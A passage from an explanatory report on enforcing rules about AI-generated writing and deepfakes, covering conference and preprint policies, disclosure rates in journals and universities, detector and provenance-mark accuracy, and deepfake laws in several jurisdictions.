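Because false accusations were so unlikely, ICML could impose a severe penalty with almost no risk to honest reviewers. But reviewers who knew about the detection method could evade it, so the penalty mainly deterred those who didn't know about it. The penalty also applied to co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague wrote a review.

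The result depended on how strict the rule was as well as how good the evidence was. The trace showed only that a reviewer had used AI at some point, which was enough to prove a violation of a complete ban. Under the permissive policy, a reviewer could legitimately have given the paper to a chatbot, so the same trace would have proved much less. ICML therefore loosened its rule for many reviewers and enforced the ban far more strictly against the rest.

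### Limits that ignore AI use

arXiv's cap of two papers a month, in force since October 2026, avoids questions of proof. Avasthi (2026) adds that people can have only three submissions under consideration at once, and that rejected papers count towards the limit.

Boboris says that before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited submissions, and moderators had to restrain only a few unusually prolific people. The papers that arXiv received in September generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteers, or about two tickets for every nine papers.

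Members of a large collaboration can easily get around the cap by taking turns submitting papers. telescoper (2026), a blog on astronomy and open-access publishing, points out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author.

Submissions rose to a record of about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. So the cap had no visible effect on the total in its first month. It may still have slowed growth, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But it can only restrain people who submit a lot, not a growing number of people who each submit one or two papers.

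Avasthi objects that arXiv has tied the pace of science to its volunteers' available time. A researcher who uses AI to get real results faster now has to wait, as does someone who produces worthless papers in bulk, because the rule doesn't judge how people work. A better rule would distinguish good papers from bad ones, but arXiv lacks the reading time to do that.

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, limited submissions by topic instead. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away most papers about AI, whether a person or an AI had written them. Cohen (2026), its director, wrote that the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give the server time to draft a policy. Moderators can tell whether a paper is about AI much more easily than whether its author used AI. But the pause also shut out researchers who had written about AI without using it.

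### Why universities chose differently

Universities can enforce a ban by holding supervised exams, but no journal can supervise a research team for the months it spends writing a paper. A conference that wants to limit AI writing has to trust authors, look for evidence in what they submit, or restrict submissions regardless of AI use.

A university also has to certify what a student has learned, so it needs to know what the student did, whereas a conference mainly needs to decide which papers deserve its reviewers' time. The NeurIPS chairs argued that even a careful author who submits recognisably AI-written text burdens reviewers, because they can't tell whether anyone has checked it. On that view the text itself is the problem, and a detector is better at identifying a kind of text than at establishing what a person did. The argument would fit a ban on text that reads as AI-written better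 than it fits the rule the chairs adopted, which allowed AI editing.

The penalties are also usually lighter than those students face. An author whose paper NeurIPS rejects can send it to another conference, while a student found guilty of misconduct may lose a degree. Lighter penalties make it easier to justify acting on less certain evidence, although a rejection can still matter a great deal to a doctoral student who needs publications to find a job.

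Conferences and websites have a stronger reason to act than schools do, because AI can increase the number of submissions they receive. The number of student essays depends on the number of students, even if AI changes how they write, but nothing comparable limits how many papers or answers people can submit. Stack Overflow's moderators banned ChatGPT because they could not keep up with checking its answers, and they would have had this problem even if most people posting them were honest.

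Better detection let NeurIPS enforce its rule on this scale, but it does not seem to be why the chairs adopted the rule. They cited the burden on reviewers and doubts about who deserved credit for the work. Stack Overflow kept its ban when detectors were at their worst, and many universities still avoid detectors even though the best ones are now much more accurate. The burden on volunteers and the inability to supervise authors explain why these institutions differ better than the quality of the detectors does.

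## Does requiring disclosure avoid the enforcement problem?

Most rule-makers that give up a ban on AI writing ask people to disclose their AI use instead. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) classified the rules of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing, and two allowed it without disclosure. The rest had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

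An editor who cannot prove that an author used AI despite a ban usually cannot prove that an author failed to disclose using it either, because the text is the same in both cases. A disclosure rule therefore reveals AI use only by authors who are willing to report it, and their honesty counts against them if readers then think less of their work.

### How many authors disclose

In April 2024 the BMJ Group, a medical publisher, began requiring authors to say whether they had used AI. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) found that authors disclosed AI use in only 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts. Earlier studies had put researchers' use at between 28% and 76%. Comparing these figures exaggerates how much use went undisclosed, because researchers who use AI may not have used it on a particular manuscript. The rate was lower at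 13 JAMA Network journals, which ask a similar question. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts, although the monthly share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

Detectors give another estimate of how much AI use authors leave undisclosed. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran one on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). It flagged 23% of the 11,959 abstracts from 2024, compared with 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. *Nature* reported that fewer than a quarter of authors had disclosed their use, but the study's abstract gives no disclosure rate. *Nature*'s figure seems more likely to refer to authors whose abstracts were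 flagged, which would put disclosure at under 6% of all authors, close to the BMJ Group's rate. If it instead refers to all authors, disclosure would roughly match the 23% of abstracts flagged, leaving almost no gap.

He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI writing help in the methods or acknowledgements. They estimated that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. This ratio does not measure how many papers broke a rule, because the sample included journals with no disclosure rule and the search missed statements elsewhere in a paper. Their more informative finding is that AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. But He and Bu did not know when each policy began, and some may have been too new to affect published papers.

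A flagged paper with no disclosure may also comply with the rules. AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) for its meetings let authors use AI to revise or translate their own writing, and call for a disclosure in the abstract only if AI produced new material. Evanko and Di Natale's detector could not distinguish these uses. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) reports that about one in eight economics working papers with AI-like prose discloses AI use, and only about one in seven that disclose AI use has AI-like prose. Most economists who disclose AI use report help with data or code, which a text detector cannot identify.

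Researchers' own accounts still suggest that much of their use of language models goes unreported. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a Springer Nature survey in which respondents said they had not disclosed about half of it. Among doctoral students and early-career researchers, the share was over three quarters.

### What students declare

King's Business School in London put a mandatory AI declaration on its coursework coversheet, but 74% of students left it incomplete, according to *Structuring Transparency* (2026). Kohli, in *Disclosure or Disarray?*, describes the same study by Chahna Gonsalves as finding that 74% of students *who used AI* did not declare it. That is a much stronger claim, because some students who left the form incomplete may not have used AI. In interviews, students blamed unclear guidelines and uneven enforcement, and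 some felt that filling in the form was like admitting to plagiarism. Ansari cites a smaller survey in which 71% of 94 respondents at one law faculty said they did not indicate in their work when they had used AI.

Requiring people to sign a statement that they did not use AI does not solve the enforcement problem. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* describes an American master's programme that made applicants attest that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, 56% of them submitted at least one essay that GPTZero confidently classified as AI-written. The admissions office did not screen essays or systematically punish violations, so a false signature carried little risk of a formal penalty. Because the programme banned AI, admitting to using it might have ended an applicant's chances. Students whose course permits AI have less to lose by disclosing that they used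 it.

### The cost of being honest

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments on how people react to disclosed AI use. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% after a disclosure. Trust fell even among people who often used AI themselves. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traced the loss of trust to beliefs that the person was working in an unusual way, less committed to the job and less authentic.

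The penalty may shrink where everyone uses AI. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Hou, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers rated identical Python code that they believed another engineer had written with or without AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that these engineers judged the AI user 9% less competent, but that almost all of the penalty came from raters who had not adopted AI themselves.

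Butler and colleagues had 447 engineers at Microsoft, 98% of whom used AI to generate code, review four code snippets each. Saying that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to ratings of the code or the author. Both ratings fell when the author was described as junior, so the experiment could detect bias from a label. However, the AI disclosure was in a short message beside the code, and some reviewers may not have noticed it.

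How much AI use someone admits to also affects how their work is rated, at least when the reviewer is an AI model. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, changed only the statement about AI use, and had six AI reviewers rate the versions. None gave significantly lower ratings for admitted help with writing, code or research. Three gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six gave lower average ratings when it said AI had done everything. Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether such a statement changes a human reviewer's rating.

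These results give authors a reason to understate their use even when they disclose it. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found one statement, word for word, in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026. In it, authors said they had used language models to help with writing and polishing, and had developed all the ideas and analyses themselves. That may have been true of all 95 papers, but readers can learn very little about any one of them from a copied statement.

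Teachers can also penalise AI use even when their university's rules do not. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* (2025) reports on interviews with 33 academics in southern China, some of whom lowered marks for suspected AI use even where it was allowed. Students who don't disclose AI use may still be penalised, because a reader may suspect it anyway. The admissions programme admitted AI users less often than similar applicants, by about 3.5 percentage points for a typical user, although none had disclosed using AI.

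### When concealment pays

Suppose a student who discloses AI help loses 5 marks because the lecturer thinks less of the essay, and a student caught concealing it loses 50. If *p* is the chance of being caught, a student who conceals it loses 50*p* marks on average. When *p* is below 10%, this is less than 5 marks, so the student does better on average by concealing the help than by disclosing it.

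For AI polishing, *p* could easily be that low. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the AI-polished peer reviews "AI" and 74.7% "human". If essays gave similar results and a university acted only on the label "AI", students who concealed AI polishing would lose about 1.5 marks on average. If the university investigated every essay not labelled "human", it would investigate about 25% of these students, and it would have to prove its case against roughly two in five of them to raise *p* to 10%.

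A rule that requires students to disclose any AI use is easier to enforce in one respect than a rule that limits how they use it. An investigator has to show only that a student used AI, not how. If the rule exempts light editing, as many publishers' rules do, the investigator also has to show that the AI did more than that.

Doubling the penalty to 100 marks would lower the threshold to 5%, but it would also punish falsely accused students more harshly. Reducing the marks students lose by disclosing from 5 to 1 would lower the threshold to 2% without that drawback. For this to happen, lecturers would have to mark disclosed work like any other, which a university can require but cannot easily check.

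The calculation leaves out conscience, and many people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. A disclosure rule can therefore be useful for learning how students work, even if it catches nobody. But it is a poor way to find serious cheating because, as *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026) points out, students who use AI in permitted ways are the most likely to declare it.

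### Declarations and audit trails

Some universities ask students to keep records so that their declarations can be checked. Illingworth (2026), in *What UK university AI policies actually do*, argues that this turns permission into surveillance. He found public AI policies at 96 of 163 UK institutions and counted words associated with education and with detection. By that measure, 83 of the 96 were mainly educational. He then read 19 of the policies closely and judged only five to be genuinely educational. Eight focused on detection, and four used educational language for what was really a compliance exercise.

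Loughborough University, for example, tells students to save AI outputs, write an acknowledgement, describe how they used AI and reference it. Illingworth calls this a way of retaining evidence for misconduct investigations. The University of Liverpool warns that a student who refuses to declare how they used AI "may be attempting to hide" that the work is not their own. Illingworth objects that students must be open about their methods while universities need not be open about how they detect AI. He expects students who feel watched to conceal more.

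Illingworth chose the 19 policies for their variety and coded them alone, so the proportions do not describe the whole sector. He also studied the wording of the policies, not what lecturers do with the records. Saved drafts may help a student who is falsely accused. Records that stay with the student until someone raises a specific concern are also much less intrusive than logs that everyone must hand in.

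The more serious weakness is that a saved chat can show that a declaration is true, but not that it is complete. A student can hand in a conversation about grammar and leave out another in which a chatbot wrote the essay. Even a university that supplied its own chatbot and kept the logs would not see how students used other chatbots. Honest students would do most of the extra work, and the university would learn little about dishonest ones.

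### Making a person answer for the result

Courts and software projects often rely on a different rule, under which whoever signs the work is responsible for it, whatever tool produced it. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for assistance. But the lawyers had violated Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates ChatGPT. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis.

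Some American judges have added their own disclosure requirements. In November 2023, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the proposal in June 2024 and reminded lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

This duty can be enforced without a text detector because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up citations. It has not kept invented material out of court, however. By November 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had catalogued more than 500 court cases worldwide involving material made up by AI. Sanctions also come after someone has spent time on the false citations, and they do not cover filings with real citations but poor reasoning.

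The guidance for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, applies the same principle to code. It allows AI coding assistants, but an AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line with which contributors certify that they have the right to submit their code. A person has to review the code, sign it and take full responsibility for it. The guidance also asks for an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool. A contributor could leave that line out without anyone noticing, but would still be responsible for the code. The maintainers who decide whether to accept the code can read and test it, although a test may not reveal a subtle flaw or code copied from a project with an incompatible licence.

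Journals combine author responsibility with disclosure. The editors in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026) agreed that authors must not shift responsibility to a tool, and they wanted disclosures to explain what the AI had contributed.

Universities cannot rely only on holding students responsible for what they submit. One teacher in *Wording Matters* (2026) grades the submitted work whether or not its errors came from AI, which gives students a reason to check a chatbot's work. But a student can take responsibility for every word of a flawless chatbot essay and still have learned nothing. The approach therefore fits a court or a software project much better than a degree.

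### Where people do disclose

The highest disclosure rates come from machine learning, where AI use is ordinary. According to Leysen and colleagues, 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 included a statement about AI use, and the conference required a section on it for 2027. None of the 160 submissions they sampled denied using AI, and 24 reported that AI had done research work largely on its own. Nobody knows how complete these statements are, but authors were willing to admit to more than using AI to polish their writing.

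How an institution asks for disclosure also affects whether people disclose. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in only 3.7% of articles from 2025, concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. Students in *Wording Matters* described acknowledging AI as routine when their teachers openly accepted its use. A course in *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) gave extra credit for disclosure, and teams reported AI use in 25 of 38 submissions for the first assignment and 17 of 39 for the second. The extra credit could also tempt teams to report AI use that didn't happen.

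*AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* (Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu, 2025) describes a course at the London School of Economics that asked its students twice in 2023/24 whether they had used AI. At first, 17% of 219 students said they had. After the second request, 55 of the 182 who had said no changed their answer, which raised the share to 42%. Grades did not differ significantly between students who declared AI use and those who didn't, so declaring it does not seem to have hurt their grades much.

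People also have more reason to disclose their AI use if it may be discovered later. In an article published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say their findings suggest that being exposed as an AI user damages trust more than disclosing it. A lawyer has to expect an opponent to check the citations, and a programmer may have to explain a patch to a maintainer months after submitting it. Students have less reason to expect later discovery, because few people look at an essay again once it has been marked.

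## Did failed detection soften the law on deepfakes?

The weakness of detectors has rarely led lawmakers to lift a ban on deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or sound that AI has made or altered. The EU and China never banned deepfakes in general, courts struck down California's limits on election deepfakes for other reasons, and bans on sexual deepfakes have grown. Weak detection probably helps explain why many deepfake laws make the companies behind AI tools attach disclosures automatically, instead of relying on users to tell the truth as a disclosure rule for essays does.

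### What a detector looks for

Developers usually build a deepfake detector by training a neural network to tell real files from fake ones. The network may learn to detect a faint border where a new face meets the original head, or movements between frames that a real camera would not record. It may also learn to detect the regular patterns that many image generators leave in the fine detail when they enlarge a small picture.

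These traces vary by type of generator. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes older image generators, the diffusion models that have largely replaced them, and tools that swap a face into real footage. A detector trained on one type may miss fakes made by another.

The traces are also easily lost. Social networks and messaging apps shrink and compress files, and as *INSIGHT* (2025) explains, this blurs or erases the fine detail that detectors rely on. A fake that has passed through several apps may therefore be harder to detect than the original file, even though it looks the same to a viewer.

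Researchers now build this damage into their tests. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) used 20,000 real and AI-generated images that had been sent through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram two to six times each. It also used photographs of images on screens. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a competition that used images from 42 generators and 36 kinds of alteration, including cropping and blurring.

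### How well detectors work

Deepfake detectors that had done almost perfectly in the laboratory did poorly on fakes from social media in 2024. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on video, audio and images that people had reported as possible fakes that year. It used AUROC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On average, scores roughly halved. The best free video detector fell from 0.96 on its original test data to 0.63 on the new collection, and one audio detector fell from 1 to 0.43.

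Commercial products did better, with the best judging 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio files correctly. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. The gap between free and paid tools was also partly due to how much effort went into tuning them. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one approach's score on the images from about 63% to 81% by choosing better training settings.

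A detector that is nearly always right about the images it flags in such a collection could be wrong about most of those it flags on a social network. The best commercial image detector missed 29% of the fakes, but 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Roughly 63% of the images in the collection were fake, so these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the real ones. If only 1% of the images on a platform were fake and a detector had the same error rates, about 42% of the images it flagged would be fake.

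Newer video generators have caused another drop in detectors' scores. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven of these generators to make 2,420 clips of a person speaking, and matched them with 271 real clips. They tested nine research detectors trained on a 2019 collection of face manipulations. One detector scored 0.94 on a recent set of face swaps and animated faces but 0.50 on the new clips, where the best of the nine scored 0.70.

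Old training data caused much of this failure. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single open-source generator, its score on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, although it had not been trained on any Veo clips. Its score on another commercial generator, Kling 3.0, did not improve, and training it on clips from a different open-source generator lowered its average score. Retraining can evidently help detectors catch up with new generators, but developers cannot count on one update to cover them all.

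*DF26* did not test commercial products, so it cannot show how well a platform that pays for detection would do. Deshmukh and colleagues compared five commercial products with 31 other detectors on 100 images they had picked to be difficult. The commercial products had the best typical results, but only 21 of the images were real, so each false alarm would raise a detector's measured false positive rate by almost five percentage points. The New York Times also tested detectors, in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, and concluded that they can help confirm a suspicion but are hard to rely on for a definitive ruling.

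### How well people do

Human viewers are not a dependable substitute. In Shykula and colleagues' experiment, people watched five-second clips without sound and recognised 52.6% of the fakes. They did better than the researchers' description of barely above chance suggests, because they labelled 24% of the real clips fake and would have labelled about the same share of the fakes that way if they couldn't tell the difference. Averaged over real and fake clips, they were right about 64% of the time.

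For one generator, however, viewers did seem to be guessing. They recognised only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, had made from the first frame of a real video. Three of the detectors did fairly well on the same clips, scoring between 0.80 and 0.84, so software can still find traces that people cannot see.

Other experiments found people only somewhat better than chance at spotting AI-generated media. The 87 participants in *Synthetic Realities* (2026) judged 60% of videos correctly and often mistook nature footage for AI. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) found an average accuracy of 54% in a test of 120 deliberately difficult images. A law that depended on ordinary viewers noticing deepfakes would miss many of them and cast doubt on real footage.

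### How provenance marking works

In provenance marking, the generator leaves a deliberate trace, so there is no need to search for accidental ones. There are two main methods, and many companies use both.

The first is signed metadata. The most widely used standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It works in three steps:

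1. When a tool makes an image, it writes a record of what made the image and when. It also calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the image.
2. The tool signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key and stores them in the file.
3. A reader, such as a website or a social network's software, checks the signature with a matching public key and calculates the hash again. If both checks succeed, the record came from the holder of the secret key, and nobody has altered the image since.

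The second method is an embedded watermark. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image in ways that people cannot see but software can detect. Because the watermark is in the picture itself, it can survive a screenshot or compression that removes the metadata.

A valid mark is strong evidence of where a file came from, because an ordinary camera would not produce one by accident and a signature is very hard to forge. But it does not show that the content is misleading. If someone uses AI to remove a lamppost from a photograph, the result may carry the same kind of mark as a picture of a riot that never happened.

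A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. The file may be real, it may come from a generator that adds no marks, or someone may have removed the mark. Suppose half of 1,000 images are AI-made and half of those still carry a readable mark. Checking for marks identifies 250 AI images, but 250 of the remaining 750 are also AI-made. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that an image is AI-made from 50% to only 33%.

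### What platforms do with the marks

Marks help ordinary viewers only if social networks read them and show a label. In October 2025 Indicator reported that five large platforms had labelled 169 of the 516 AI posts it published on them. For a second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator uploaded more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the largest share, 67%, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105.

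Results had improved by September 2026, when Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded files from ten AI tools to four platforms (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

| Platform | AI uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

The two audits used different AI tools, so Instagram may have improved less than its figures suggest. Performance can also get worse. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, YouTube labelled all the OpenAI material in Indicator's March 2026 audit but missed the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

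In September, 18 of the 23 uploads that went unlabelled carried machine-readable marks that the platform did not read or did not act on, so most of the failures were not caused by the difficulty of detecting AI. Platforms also stripped most of the metadata from files during upload, so a file that was downloaded and posted elsewhere would usually lack its Content Credentials. But the marks that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools look for survived.

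Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 posts from other users, which they found by searching for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump. They identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 had a platform label. The true share of deepfakes with labels may be lower, since the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise. But platform labels also revealed AI content in five posts where the researchers had found no clear sign of it.

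### What each law needs someone to check

Deepfake laws differ greatly in how much they depend on detection. Some can be enforced by inspecting a company's product, while others require someone to decide whether an unmarked file is a deepfake.

| Rule | Main duty | What an enforcer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | AI providers mark their output | Whether a tool's output carries a mark |
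| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Users of AI disclose deepfakes | Whether an unlabelled file is a deepfake |
| China's labelling measures | AI services mark output and platforms label it | Marks, user declarations and signs of AI |
| India's February 2026 rules | Platforms label AI content and verify users' declarations | Whether unmarked files are AI-made |
| California AI Transparency Act | AI providers mark output and offer a reader | Whether the marks and the reader work |
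| US Take It Down Act | Platforms remove reported intimate images | Whether the platform acted within 48 hours |
| EU nudification ban | Nobody supplies or uses such systems | What the system does |

A regulator can easily check compliance with the EU's marking duty by generating an image and looking for the mark. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. This gave companies time to adapt existing products, so it is not evidence that lawmakers had given up on detection.

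In June, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes how companies can comply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). By August, 82 companies and other bodies had signed the part that commits them to offer a public reader. Compliance was poor at first. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 large providers in August and found no dedicated public reader at seven. Only one of the readers it tested recognised every image from its own company's generator.

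The EU's separate duty to disclose deepfakes is much harder to enforce. It falls on whoever uses AI to make one, so an investigator who finds an unlabelled video must first establish that it is fake. The duty exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, who may include many of those who post deepfakes. The definition of a deepfake is also hard to apply. Even with a detailed codebook, Rijsbosch and colleagues' trained annotators often disagreed at first about whether a post met the legal criteria.

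China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, allow for the limits of detection by matching the label to the strength of the evidence. AI services must add both a visible label and metadata. A platform that finds the metadata must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no metadata, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares AI use, and as suspected AI-generated when it only finds signs of AI. Wrongly labelling content as suspected does less harm than wrongly removing it.

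India imposed more duties on its platforms. Under rules in force since 20 February 2026, large platforms must ask users whether a post is AI-generated and use technical measures to verify the answer. The rules also require a prominent label but don't specify its size. An earlier draft would have made visible labels cover at least 10% of an image, but the government dropped that minimum after technology companies objected that it was rigid and impractical.

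That change softened the law, but failed detection was not the cause, since anyone can measure a label. In the same rules, the government cut platforms' deadline for removing unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three. It also kept the duty to verify users' declarations, the part of the rules that current detectors are least able to support.

### California's adjustment

California provides better evidence that technical limits can change a labelling law. The state's AI Transparency Act originally required large AI providers to offer an "AI detection tool" and give users the option of a visible label. The act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), it originally applied to systems with more than a million monthly users.

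Less than two months later, the state amended the law. Senate Bill 1000 (text in CalMatters, 2026) renames the detection tool a "disclosure verification tool" and drops the optional visible label. Providers must still embed a hidden mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. In its findings, the legislature describes provenance technology as "still developing" and warns that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust.

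The new name is more accurate, because a company's reader mainly finds the marks that the company itself added. The amendment softened the law only in part. California dropped an optional label and a misleading name, but it also removed the million-user threshold, so the duties that regulators can check now cover many more providers.

### Why the election laws fell

California did lose two stricter laws on deceptive election deepfakes, both enacted in September 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label them, and AB 2839 let people sue users who posted them. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris that Elon Musk reposted, challenged both laws, and the platforms X and Rumble also challenged AB 2655.

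On 5 August 2025, federal judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post, overrode California's AB 2655. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that he thought no part of the law could survive. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, also relies on Section 230. The court did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated free speech, because the state agreed not to enforce it against internet services.

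Later that month Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He had already blocked the law in October 2024, about two weeks after its enactment, according to *Almost Every First-Generation State AI Law Has Failed* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represented Kohls.

Neither ruling was based on failures of detection. Nobody needed a detector to establish that Kohls had used AI, and a perfect one would not have changed his right to publish a parody or resolved AB 2655's conflict with the platforms' immunity under Section 230. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, the challengers also argued that AB 2655 would lead to self-censorship. Poor detection might have strengthened that argument, because a platform that cannot reliably identify deepfakes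 has more reason to remove lawful posts.

### Why bans on sexual deepfakes have grown

In October 2025, about six weeks after the second ruling, California's governor signed new protections against deepfake pornography, according to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025). Detectors were no better at recognising sexual deepfakes than political ones. If their failure had weakened the election laws, it should have discouraged these protections too.

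Sexual deepfakes are easier to regulate partly because the person shown knows they are fake and can report them. The law can also make it irrelevant whether an image is fake by banning the publication of any intimate image without consent.

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, does this. It made knowingly publishing such images a crime and gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for removal requests. After a valid request from the person shown, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Software can find exact copies by comparing files, which is far easier than deciding whether AI made them.

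Removal on notice creates a different risk of error, because someone could falsely report a lawful image and a platform with 48 hours to decide may delete it. The act protects platforms that remove material in good faith and does not require them to offer the person who posted it an appeal. Critics reasonably fear that people will use the process to suppress criticism or legal pornography. A better deepfake detector would do little to prevent this, because the platform must also judge whether the image is intimate and whether the person shown consented.

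In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Creating one, or asking someone else to, became a crime in February 2026. The government also set out to ban nudification tools through its Crime and Policing Bill. The ban on creation is the hardest of these to enforce, because the victim may never find out about an image that isn't shared. Police may still find evidence on a suspect's phone or in an app's payment records.

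The EU has also banned some of the tools. Lawmakers added two prohibitions to the AI Act, one on nudification systems and one on systems that make child sexual abuse material, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Because the bans apply to supply as well as use, a regulator can investigate an app before any victim complains.

Apps need customers, so they have to advertise, appear in search results and take payments, which makes them visible. But visibility does not guarantee enforcement, as Shultz and Mantzarlis's test of popular sites showed. The approach is also weaker against people who run open image models on their own computers, because there is no app or supplier for a regulator to block.

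These bans therefore grew where enforcers had other ways to find violations, but moral urgency mattered too. The images severely harm victims and have little value as speech, so lawmakers might well have passed the bans even if they had been harder to enforce. Victims' reports and visible suppliers explain why the bans can work without a detector better than they explain why lawmakers passed them.

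### Labels and people who want to deceive

A common objection to labelling laws is that they burden honest people and miss malicious ones. A company that uses AI in an advertisement will probably keep the label, while someone who fakes a politician's confession can remove it or use a generator that doesn't add one.

The September audit gives this objection some support. Posts the researchers found through terms such as "madewithai" were generally much more likely to carry a label than posts about war or elections. People who advertise their AI use have little reason to hide it. Disclosure can also reduce a post's audience. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labelled posts received less engagement.

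Incomplete labelling may even help deceivers, because viewers who get used to seeing labels on AI content may be more likely to trust an unlabelled fake. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research that found this effect. They also cite research in which labels on AI images made people less likely to believe true claims that the images illustrated. Labelling nearly all AI content would reduce the first problem but not the second.

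Still, many misleading images come from people who don't try to hide that they used AI. Someone may make a picture of a flood as a joke, and thousands of others may share it believing it is real. An automatic label can correct that mistake without anyone having to prove intent to deceive. This is a good reason to keep labeling rules, as long as nobody relies on them to stop a determined forger.

Another reply is to mark authentic material instead of detecting fakes. A camera can sign a photograph when it takes it, and a news organisation can sign its edited version, so that readers can check both. The incentives favour this approach, because an honest photographer wants to keep the mark and a forger would have to fake one. California has adopted part of this idea. CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) summarises the state's law, which requires large platforms to show standard provenance data instead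 of removing it and sets rules for makers of cameras and recording devices. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the requirements start in January 2027 for platforms and January 2028 for devices.

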